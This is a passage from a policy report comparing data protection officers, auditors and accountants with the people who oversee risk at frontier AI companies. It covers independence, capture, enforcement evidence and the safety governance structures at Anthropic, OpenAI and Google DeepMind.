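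Many officers were short of time or money. In the median country, only 46% of officers worked full time in the role. Public bodies, which almost always need an officer, did worse than companies. In surveys of only the private sector, an average of 91% of respondents thought the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in surveys of only the public sector. Officers in public bodies were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget.

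An organisation can use the budget to put pressure on an officer without breaking the ban on dismissal. In the median country, only 47% of officers with a budget managed it themselves. One authority warned that officers who depend on the organisation for money may hold back criticism for fear of cuts. Reports of dismissal or punishment were rare, at no more than 4.35% in any country, though an officer who never objects is also unlikely to be punished.

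#### Conflicting tasks and access to the top

Many officers had tasks that could compromise their independence. On average, 36% of respondents said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, which the officer is supposed to check. About 21% said the officer took part in decisions on how to use personal data, and 20% said the officer was responsible for whether that use was lawful. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said the officer belonged to the highest level of management. Many of these arrangements come close to what the court ruled out in the X-FAB case, though not all of them are illegal.

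The GDPR bans any instructions to data protection officers on how they do their job, yet 14% of respondents in the median country said that the officer received them. The regulation also requires officers to report to top management, but on average 17% of respondents said that the officer was not expected to do so. Another 45% said that the officer reported only once or twice a year. One authority found organisation charts with a "dotted line" between the officer and top management, similar to the link between Wells Fargo's retail risk officer and its central risk department.

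The replies also differed according to who answered:

| Average share of respondents who said that... | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| the officer is consulted on data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| the officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| the organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Organisations gave more favourable answers than officers each time. Most authorities surveyed either organisations or officers, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. But the pattern also fits organisations' incentive to appear compliant. Phil Lee, a privacy consultant quoted in IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, pointed out that an organisation's answers could lead a regulator to open an investigation. The EDPB noticed that replies about compliance were more positive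 in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys.

The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results encouraging because most respondents said officers had the skills, information and resources they needed. Natalija Bitiukova, IKEA's data protection officer, was more worried, telling the IAPP that officers who cannot reach the highest management will struggle to do the job the law gives them.

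Answers that reflect badly on an organisation deserve more trust than favourable ones, because an organisation gains nothing by telling its regulator that it instructs its data protection officer or keeps the officer away from top management. Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions, which went out in 24 languages, but the true rates of such problems are probably higher than those reported in the survey.

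### Influential officers and captured ones

Two lines of research, based largely on interviews, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether an officer changes what a company builds, which regulators' questionnaires can't show. Much of this research concerned American companies, whose privacy officers do not have the GDPR's protection.

The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they found that American companies had developed much stronger privacy practices than the country's patchy laws would suggest. The Federal Trade Commission's broad powers, laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and the fear of losing customers' trust had made privacy a business risk. Companies needed someone who could interpret vague and changing expectations,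 which gave the privacy officer influence over strategy.

Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) extended the comparison to Germany, Spain, France and Britain. Privacy officers in Germany and the United States tended to have high rank, access to senior executives, and colleagues inside the business units who helped build privacy into products. Those in France and Spain more often worked to satisfy formal legal requirements. Legal protection cannot be the only source of an officer's influence, because German officers had strong protection and American ones had almost none.

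Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, doubted that this influence reached the people who designed the products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff. He found that many engineers gave privacy little thought or took it to mean little more than security, and that they often had little contact with the privacy office. A chief privacy officer could take an ambitious view of the job and still have little effect on the company's products.

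In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman argued that technology companies also change how their privacy staff think. Many of these staff sincerely believe that they protect users, but the company decides which questions they may raise, how early they see a product and what counts as success. They come to treat privacy as a matter of notices, consent forms and completed assessments, which leave data collection largely intact. Pernell and colleagues described the same kind of capture without threats in banks, and it often ends in symbolic compliance. The GDPR's ban on dismissal would do little to prevent it, since a company has no reason to dismiss someone who shares its view of the job.

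The accounts partly conflict because the researchers spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose respected leaders, who had reason to describe their work as important and whose companies were probably better than average. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what an officer can achieve, but not of what most do. Waldman's engineers could say whether privacy advice had reached them, but may not have known when a privacy officer had persuaded executives to drop a project before it reached the design team.

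Waldman's account seems the better guide to an ordinary company, because the EDPB's figures fit it. Only a fifth to a quarter of respondents say that the officer is always consulted, so many decisions about data must go ahead without the officer. Bamberger and Mulligan's findings suggest that this might improve if the officer held a high rank, privacy staff worked inside the business units, and the company feared how a regulator or the public would react.

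### Whether officers prevent breaches

None of this research shows that companies with officers have fewer data breaches or break the law less often. Bamberger and Mulligan studied how companies organised privacy work, and Waldman studied how that work affected design. The EDPB's study did not compare breach rates, and could not have done so fairly because its common questionnaire did not cover organisations' size or the kind of data they processed.

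Comparing organisations that have data protection officers with those that don't would mislead, for the same reasons that safety officers are hard to assess. The GDPR requires officers in organisations that handle a lot of sensitive data, which have more of it to lose. Counting fines would not help either, since Proximus was fined only because it had reported a breach.

Germany's decision to raise its threshold in 2019 offers a better test. Many companies with 10 to 19 employees regularly processing personal data no longer had to appoint an officer, while those with 20 or more still did. Researchers comparing the two groups would need to use public complaints, random inspections or another measure that doesn't depend on companies' own reporting, because a company that loses its officer may also stop noticing its breaches.

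### Britain's plan to give the job to a manager

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on officers when it left the EU. In 2021 the government proposed dropping the requirement to appoint one, arguing that organisations should have more freedom in how they manage data protection. Most consultation respondents who addressed the proposal disagreed with it, partly because they feared a loss of expertise and independence.

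The government went ahead with the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which it introduced in July 2022 and replaced with a revised version in March 2023. The bill would have required public bodies, and organisations whose use of data was likely to create a high risk to people, to name a "senior responsible individual". This person had to be a senior manager, meaning someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the organisation. They would have monitored compliance, handled complaints and dealt with the regulator, or delegated these tasks.

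The British bill would have reversed the GDPR's approach. The EU court keeps people who decide how to use data out of the post, while the bill would have required an organisation to appoint a senior manager who might well make such decisions. If a task created a conflict of interest for the manager, somebody else would have had to do it. The bill would also have protected both of them from dismissal or penalty for carrying out these tasks.

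A senior manager would have had more authority than most data protection officers, because they could change a product or find money for a repair. But a specialist who took over a task because the manager had a conflict of interest might have had to criticise that same manager. Britain's banking rules make a named manager responsible and let regulators fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps. The bill copied only the first part, so a manager with a sales target would have had little new reason to give data protection priority.

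The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The next government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not include the role of senior responsible individual, so Britain kept the data protection officer. It therefore never tested whether giving the job to senior managers would work better.

### Germany's stricter appointment rule

German politicians have debated repealing the national rule that requires companies to appoint a data protection officer once they have 20 people regularly processing personal data. Supporters of repeal say the rule imposes a cost on small companies that most of their European competitors do not face. Officers' associations reply that without the rule, a small company would still have all its other GDPR duties but would lose the person who understands them.

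After repeal, Article 37 of the GDPR would still require some organisations in Germany to have a data protection officer. A hospital would need one, as would a company that tracked people on a large scale, but a manufacturer that mainly held ordinary staff and customer records probably would not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. As proposed, it would amend other parts of the GDPR, including the rules on reporting breaches, but not Articles 37 to 39, which govern the post.

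Repeal would also make some officers easier to dismiss. The strict German protection against dismissal that the court upheld in Leistritz covers private companies' officers only where the law makes the appointment compulsory. A company that no longer had to appoint an officer could keep one voluntarily, and the GDPR would still forbid it to punish that person for doing the job. But it could dismiss the officer in a reorganisation under ordinary employment law, as Leistritz had tried to do.

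## Chartered accountants and auditors

British law licenses company auditors, unlike data protection officers. Only a registered auditor can sign the audit report that larger companies must file with their accounts, and an auditor who does the work badly can lose that right. Of the five fields, company audit is the fullest example of a specialist profession. It shows how much independence a licence gives an auditor paid by the company they audit.

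### From bankruptcy work to a monopoly

In the mid-19th century many Scottish accountants depended on bankruptcy work, such as managing a failed trader's property for the creditors. They formed their first professional societies in 1853. Kedslie concludes in *An analysis of the factors influencing the formation and policies* that proposed changes to bankruptcy law were the main reason they did so. In 1854 a royal charter made the Edinburgh society a corporate body.

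The Scottish societies soon made membership hard to get. Edinburgh charged apprentices 100 guineas and held oral examinations from 1855 (Anderson, Edwards and Chandler, 2005, *Constructing the 'well qualified' chartered accountant in England and Wales*). In England, members of five societies founded in the 1870s obtained a charter in 1880 for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Anybody could still work as an accountant, so the institute promoted "chartered accountant" as a mark of long training and hard examinations. These requirements taught people the job and kept out those who could not afford the fees, which gives both Freidson and Larson some support.

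Parliament required company audits long before it required auditors to be qualified. It made audits compulsory in 1844 to guard against fraud, made them optional in 1856, and made them compulsory again for most companies in 1900. The Competition Commission's *Development of the statutory financial audit* notes that a government committee considered requiring a professional qualification in 1918 but found no "mischief which requires remedy".

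By then most large companies used qualified accountants as auditors. Shareholders had often audited their own companies in the early Victorian period, but accountants gradually replaced them. Edwards and West (2021), in *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence*, report that in 1886 professionally qualified accountants audited 77% of the listed British companies whose auditors are known. In 1926, certified accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange, although American law did not yet require it.

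The *Companies Act 1947* limited company auditing to members of recognised accountancy bodies and others approved by the Board of Trade, a government department. These others could include people who had practised as accountants before the Act. Some private companies could still appoint anyone. The Companies Act 1948 kept the rule, and by 1967 the department recognised four bodies, according to Hansard (1967). *Advising on the Act*, a history of the department's advisory committees, found that for ten years the department used unauthorised means to limit the approval of unqualified auditors.

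The qualification rule came 93 years after the first charter. Creditors created the early demand for accountants, and investors in companies run by strangers added to it. The law confirmed a position that accountants had largely won in the market. The delay gave the professional bodies time to develop examinations and the courts time to settle what a competent audit was. In 1896 a judge in the Kingston Cotton Mill case called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Auditors had to use reasonable care and investigate fully if something looked suspicious, but did not have to assume dishonesty.

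### Auditors, company accountants and internal auditors

To work as an auditor in Britain, a chartered accountant must also register with a recognised supervisory body and meet its rules, as HMRC's *Enquiry Manual* explains. The ICAEW had 158,000 members by 2022, according to its *Tracing an accountancy ancestor*. Many of them work inside companies instead, where they prepare accounts or run finance departments. Companies can also give those jobs to people with no qualification.

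Internal auditors can earn a certificate by examination from the Institute of Internal Auditors, founded in 1941, but they do not need one to do the job.

| | External auditor | Chartered accountant in a finance department | Internal auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the job | Registered auditors only | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who chooses them | Shareholders vote, usually on the directors' advice | Management | The board should appoint the head |
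| What they can do about a problem | Refuse to give the accounts a clean opinion | Object, escalate or refuse to take part | Report to the board |
| Professional penalty for serious failure | Fines and loss of the right to audit | Expulsion from the chartered body | Loss of the certificate |

An external auditor cannot rewrite a company's accounts or stop it trading. But a refusal to give a clean opinion can frighten lenders and investors, so companies usually change their accounts to avoid a refusal. An accountant employed by a company has the same training and a similar ethical code, but the law does not require anyone to obtain their signature.

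### Paid by the company under audit

An audit is supposed to protect shareholders from the directors, but directors have long had a large say in who does it. Edwards and West quote a witness who told a parliamentary committee in 1849 that directors generally picked the auditors, because they could sway the shareholders' vote. A former railway chairman told the same committee that an audit by somebody who depended on the directors would be worse than none. In 2013 the Competition Commission found that auditors "compete to satisfy management rather than shareholder demand" when the two conflict.

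Many firms also sell advice to the companies they audit. This practice, too, dates from the Victorian era. Edwards and West studied 69 companies that paid for a "continuous audit", in which accountants checked the books throughout the year. Directors used it mostly to catch mistakes and theft by their staff, so the shareholders' auditor was partly working as a management consultant.

In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo argued that a large audit firm's reputation can keep it honest. She defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a misstatement and reports it. Keeping a client is profitable, which tempts the auditor not to report what it finds. But an auditor caught doing this may lose other clients, and a large firm has more clients to lose.

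Suppose each client is worth £1 million in profit, and that hiding a misstatement saves one client but carries a 20% chance of exposure, after which a tenth of the other clients leave. A firm with 100 clients would expect to lose £1.98 million by hiding the misstatement, more than the £1 million it would save, so it should report it. A firm with five clients would expect to lose only £80,000, so it does better by hiding it.

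In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that auditors often give way to clients without realising it, contrary to what DeAngelo assumed. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely read a doubtful case in the client's favour. Each small concession makes the next one harder to refuse, because refusing would mean admitting that last year's accounts were wrong too.

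In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged some ambiguous accounts. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounting than those told to imagine working for a company that did business with it. The experiment involved no real client or money, so the pressure to accept a client's accounting could be stronger in an actual audit, but so could the fear of being sued.

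If auditors' bias is unconscious, the threat of punishment will do little to reduce it, because people do not expect to be punished for a judgement they think is right. Bazerman and his colleagues therefore wanted to remove the causes of the bias. Companies would appoint auditors for a fixed term and could not dismiss them before it ended. Auditors could not sell other services to the companies they audited or take jobs there.

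### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accountancy firms and had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, slightly more than half of it for non-audit work. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning the firm had strong reason to protect its reputation.

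Partners at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, knew that Enron was risky. In February 2001 a group of them discussed whether to drop the client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen removed him from Enron's work that March after Enron complained about him.

DeAngelo was right about the penalty. In early 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The accounting researchers Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that the share prices of Andersen's other large clients then fell. Many clients soon left. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

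The risk of collapse had not kept Andersen honest. Thousands of partners shared the firm's reputation, but the standing of David Duncan, the lead partner on the Enron audit, depended heavily on Enron. He therefore had much more to gain from keeping Enron happy than the average partner did. Wells Fargo had a similar problem when its retail risk officer reported to the head of retail. Earlier penalties had also been mild. In June 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, and the firm kept most of its business.

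Unconscious bias can explain why Andersen's auditors accepted one doubtful method after another. It is a poor explanation for removing Bass, since the partners knew what he objected to, and an even poorer one for destroying documents. The partners may still have believed they had the risk under control. The case shows that concern for its reputation can fail to restrain even a very large firm, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

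### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution checks in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at some factories but not others.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. They had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not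 taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work.
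- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

#### False reports and pollution

The old system was largely a sham. At plants still under it, auditors reported 93% of soot and dust readings as within the legal limit, but repeat checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

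The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. The drop is therefore unlikely to have happened simply because the new system attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

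The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time. It seldom did either for small violations. Honest audits therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to clean up. Accurate reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had been unwilling to act.

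#### What can be applied elsewhere

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence of the bonus's effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a fixed fee but no repeat checks could still make up the readings and keep the fee.

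The auditors in the experiment needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and certification from the state regulator, but they were not chartered accountants. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a self-governing profession adds, but much stronger evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthful they are, even when their qualifications stay the same.

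The study also tests deliberate cheating better than unconscious bias. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, and an engineer can expose the lie by measuring the same chimney. But a company's estimate of how many customers will pay their debts may take years to prove wrong, and reasonable auditors may disagree about it. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

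Gujarat kept much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the state's regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Plants pay the fixed fee, and software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits each plant. Duflo and colleagues followed the experimental system for only two years and warned that auditors and the people checking them might learn to collude.

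### From self-regulation to public inspectors

Before Enron collapsed, the American audit profession mostly regulated itself, and large firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, and found its quality controls sound. The review was made public in January 2002, the month after Enron went bankrupt.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced that system for listed companies by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes failures. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The SEC supervises the board and appoints its members. The Act also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

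The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing and paying the auditor. Three former chairmen of the SEC had urged Congress to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not. The company still pays its auditor, though its managers now have less say.

Public inspectors can be captured too. From 2015, KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from the board's staff, some of whom had taken or wanted jobs at KPMG. KPMG reworked some of the audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

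#### Britain after Carillion

The construction and services company Carillion collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had given Carillion's accounts a clean opinion in March 2017, four months before the company announced an £845 million write-down. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors in Britain, eventually fined KPMG £21 million.

The government had meanwhile received three sets of recommendations. In one, a 2018 review, John Kingman described the FRC as a "ramshackle house" and proposed a new regulator with stronger legal powers. In another, from 2019, the Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the four largest firms run their audit and consulting businesses separately, and that most large companies be audited jointly by two firms.

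Donald Brydon's review, also in 2019, went further and recommended making corporate auditing a profession separate from accountancy. Brydon expected companies to need audits of other areas besides their finances, such as cyber security, and thought experts in those areas should be able to join the profession. His proposal is relevant to AI because it would have allowed people with very different technical training to belong to one profession with common principles and a common regulator.

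### Whether inspections improved audits

The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, compared with 46% in 2023. A deficiency usually means the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. These figures are a poor measure of audits in general because inspectors pick many risky audits and can become stricter or more lenient over time.

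Better evidence comes from foreign audit firms whose clients list their shares in America. For years some governments, including China's, blocked the board from inspecting audit firms in their countries, so researchers can compare firms that faced inspection with firms that didn't. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and that their clients manipulated profits less. The selection problem is reduced because governments decided which auditors could be inspected, although countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways.

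Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied the gradual introduction of inspections in the United States. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profit figures after an auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Investors could be mistaken, but the result agrees with Lamoreaux's. The two studies are reasonable evidence that inspection improved audits, and stronger evidence than there is for any of the company officers examined so far.

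### Reforms in 2026

American policy has turned towards lighter rules for audit firms. In June 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul the board's inspections and its new standard for firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The standard, adopted in 2024, would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping this requirement.

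The board named 12 people to a council on modernising inspections in July, and in August it planned to close the office that represented investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). It is still pursuing enforcement, and Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026) describes five new units that will investigate particular kinds of misconduct. But if inspections become less demanding, the studies of their earlier effects will be a weaker guide to what they achieve now.

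In Britain, the main change after Carillion happened without a new law. The four largest firms agreed to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their businesses by 2024. In July 2024 ministers promised a draft bill to replace the FRC, but the council was still in place in November 2026. That month the Treasury also abandoned a plan for statutory regulation of actuaries, who assess insurance and pension risks. The FRC will continue to oversee them under a voluntary agreement, according to Stapleton (2026), in *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform*.

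The British government also wants fewer companies to need an audit, and from 7 September to 30 November 2026 it consulted on whether to exempt medium-sized companies. Salvador (2026), in *UK considers wider audit exemptions in company reporting overhaul*, says ministers were also seeking evidence on whether this would make it harder for such companies to raise money. The government expects its whole overhaul of company reporting to save businesses more than £450 million a year, according to the business department's *Firms freed from 'pen-pushing paperwork' and costly red tape* (2026). The exemption would restore some of the choice companies had between 1856 and 1900, and would show how many medium-sized companies would pay for an audit voluntarily.

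### Accountants who defy their employer

Chartered accountants inside companies are the closest match to a licensed AI evaluator on a developer's payroll. Since 2017 an international ethics code, which British accountancy bodies have adopted, has set out what they should do if they suspect their employer of breaking the law. They should raise the matter with a superior and, if necessary, take it higher. Senior accountants must also try to have the damage put right and consider whether to go further. The code allows, but does not require, accountants to override their duty of confidentiality and tell a public authority, where the law permits it.

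There is little public evidence on how often employed accountants use this permission. Experience with a stricter American rule for external auditors suggests they may do so rarely. Since 1995, auditors who find a serious illegal act that the client's board fails to deal with have had to make sure the SEC finds out. The SEC received only about 30 such reports between 1996 and early 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some boards may have dealt with problems before a report was necessary, but auditors clearly missed or tolerated others.

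Employees who expose fraud often suffer for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had been dismissed, left under pressure or been given different duties. The study did not separate accountants from other staff, but it gives little reason to think that an accountant could object safely.

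Sherron Watkins of Enron was a certified accountant who had worked for Andersen. In August 2001 she warned Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Within days an outside lawyer was advising Enron on the risks of dismissing her. She kept her job, but Enron did not correct its accounts until that autumn, when its problems were already becoming public.

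At the telecoms company WorldCom, Betty Vinson, a manager in the accounting department, was told to make false entries that hid the company's costs. She objected and thought about resigning, but she was her family's main earner and made the entries. She later served five months in prison.

WorldCom's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, uncovered the fraud in 2002. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone her investigation, but she took it to the head of the board's audit committee. Within weeks the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. Cooper and Sullivan were both certified accountants. Unlike Vinson, Cooper also had a job that allowed her to investigate and a direct route to the board.

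Internal auditors sometimes come under pressure to change their findings. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for a 2015 study published by the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation. More than half said that somebody had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding. The institute represents internal auditors, so it had little reason to exaggerate how often this happens.

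Reporting to the board can also put pressure on auditors. In a 2010 experiment, Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose asked internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a company. Those who would have to report a high risk directly to the audit committee felt more personally threatened than those who would report it to management, and they rated the risk lower. Managers may resent an auditor who bypasses them to report bad news, and the auditor still has to work with them afterwards.

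## How frontier AI companies staff risk oversight today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on salaried employees to find and judge the risks of their models, and on senior executives to decide how to respond. None of these people needs a licence, and no professional body could bar them from the work for approving a dangerous model. The companies publish test results for new models and have disclosed many incidents, but none has shown whether its overseers make harm less likely. The companies differ more in who appoints the overseers, what the overseers can stop and how well they are protected.

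### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes one employee responsible for seeing that the company follows it. Under the version in force from October 2024, this Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both had to approve the release of a model that might need stronger safeguards. Either could hold up such a release, so the officer had more authority than a European data protection officer. The officer also received staff reports of breaches and told the board about serious ones.

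In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder is hard to ignore or push out, which matters given how Wells Fargo treated its risk staff. But Kaplan also helped lead the research whose risks he had to judge, and he owned part of the company. European law would not let a data protection officer hold a second job that created such a conflict.

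The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a more distant check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. But the trust can't block a particular release, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

The officer's authority also depends on what the policy requires, because an officer who enforces the company's own rules has less to enforce when the company relaxes them. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to hold back a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that commitment. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, urges Anthropic to reverse the change.

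### OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's risks and recommends whether to release it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group, which would give this advisory body a veto.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above both. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's safety thresholds. On paper, this is the clearest power to stop a release at any of the three companies. But the committee's members are part-time directors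 who depend on staff to tell them about problems, as the board of Wells Fargo did.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU rules, divides legal responsibility for its models between two subsidiaries, one for the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland, for the EU. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee the most severe risks for EU purposes. The framework does not name an executive who is personally responsible for any of those risks, but it lists the people who may propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel.

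In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The merger could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, much as the companies Bamberger and Mulligan admired placed privacy staff inside business units. It also makes one executive responsible for both the pace of research and the judgement that its results are safe.

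The fate of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) attributed this to a restructuring. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Even on OpenAI's account, the company has repeatedly changed the leadership of its safety work. It had already moved the Preparedness team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the role too. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had been studying how to control AI systems more capable than people.

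OpenAI can abolish a safety team or change whom it reports to without showing that anyone did their job badly. A protected officer would have some defence against this, as Leistritz's data protection officer did in Germany, but OpenAI's safety staff have no equivalent protection for their posts.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, assigns much of its risk oversight to committees of senior staff. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired in 2025 by the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility, reviews the laboratory's projects and models.

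The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that when a model came close to a dangerous capability, a response plan would go to "appropriate" bodies, such as either of these councils or a third one at Google. It did not specify which body would decide if they disagreed. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which of them, if any, could halt a release without top executives' agreement. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

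Committees can combine knowledge that no single officer has, and a chief operating officer can redirect staff and money in ways a specialist cannot. But members of these councils also help run the laboratory. If one of its models later caused serious harm, each member could say the decision was collective, as British bankers did after the financial crisis. Google DeepMind's framework gives members no special protection if they object.

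### What the companies have promised in writing

In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of the companies' safety frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

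Scores for staffing were especially low, with a median of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development.

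These scores measure published commitments rather than what the companies do. A company might have a powerful risk officer and never mention the post in its framework, or describe the post at length and ignore the officer's advice. Anthropic's 75% doesn't show that its officer has ever stopped anything. The standard is also partly SaferAI's own, because Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, had led the earlier paper from which the criteria came. Still, the gap between the typical company and best practice was widest in governance, which is telling because a company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific breakthrough. A company that matched its rivals' strongest commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. The same exercise would have produced only 39% for risk analysis, where some of the necessary science does not yet exist.

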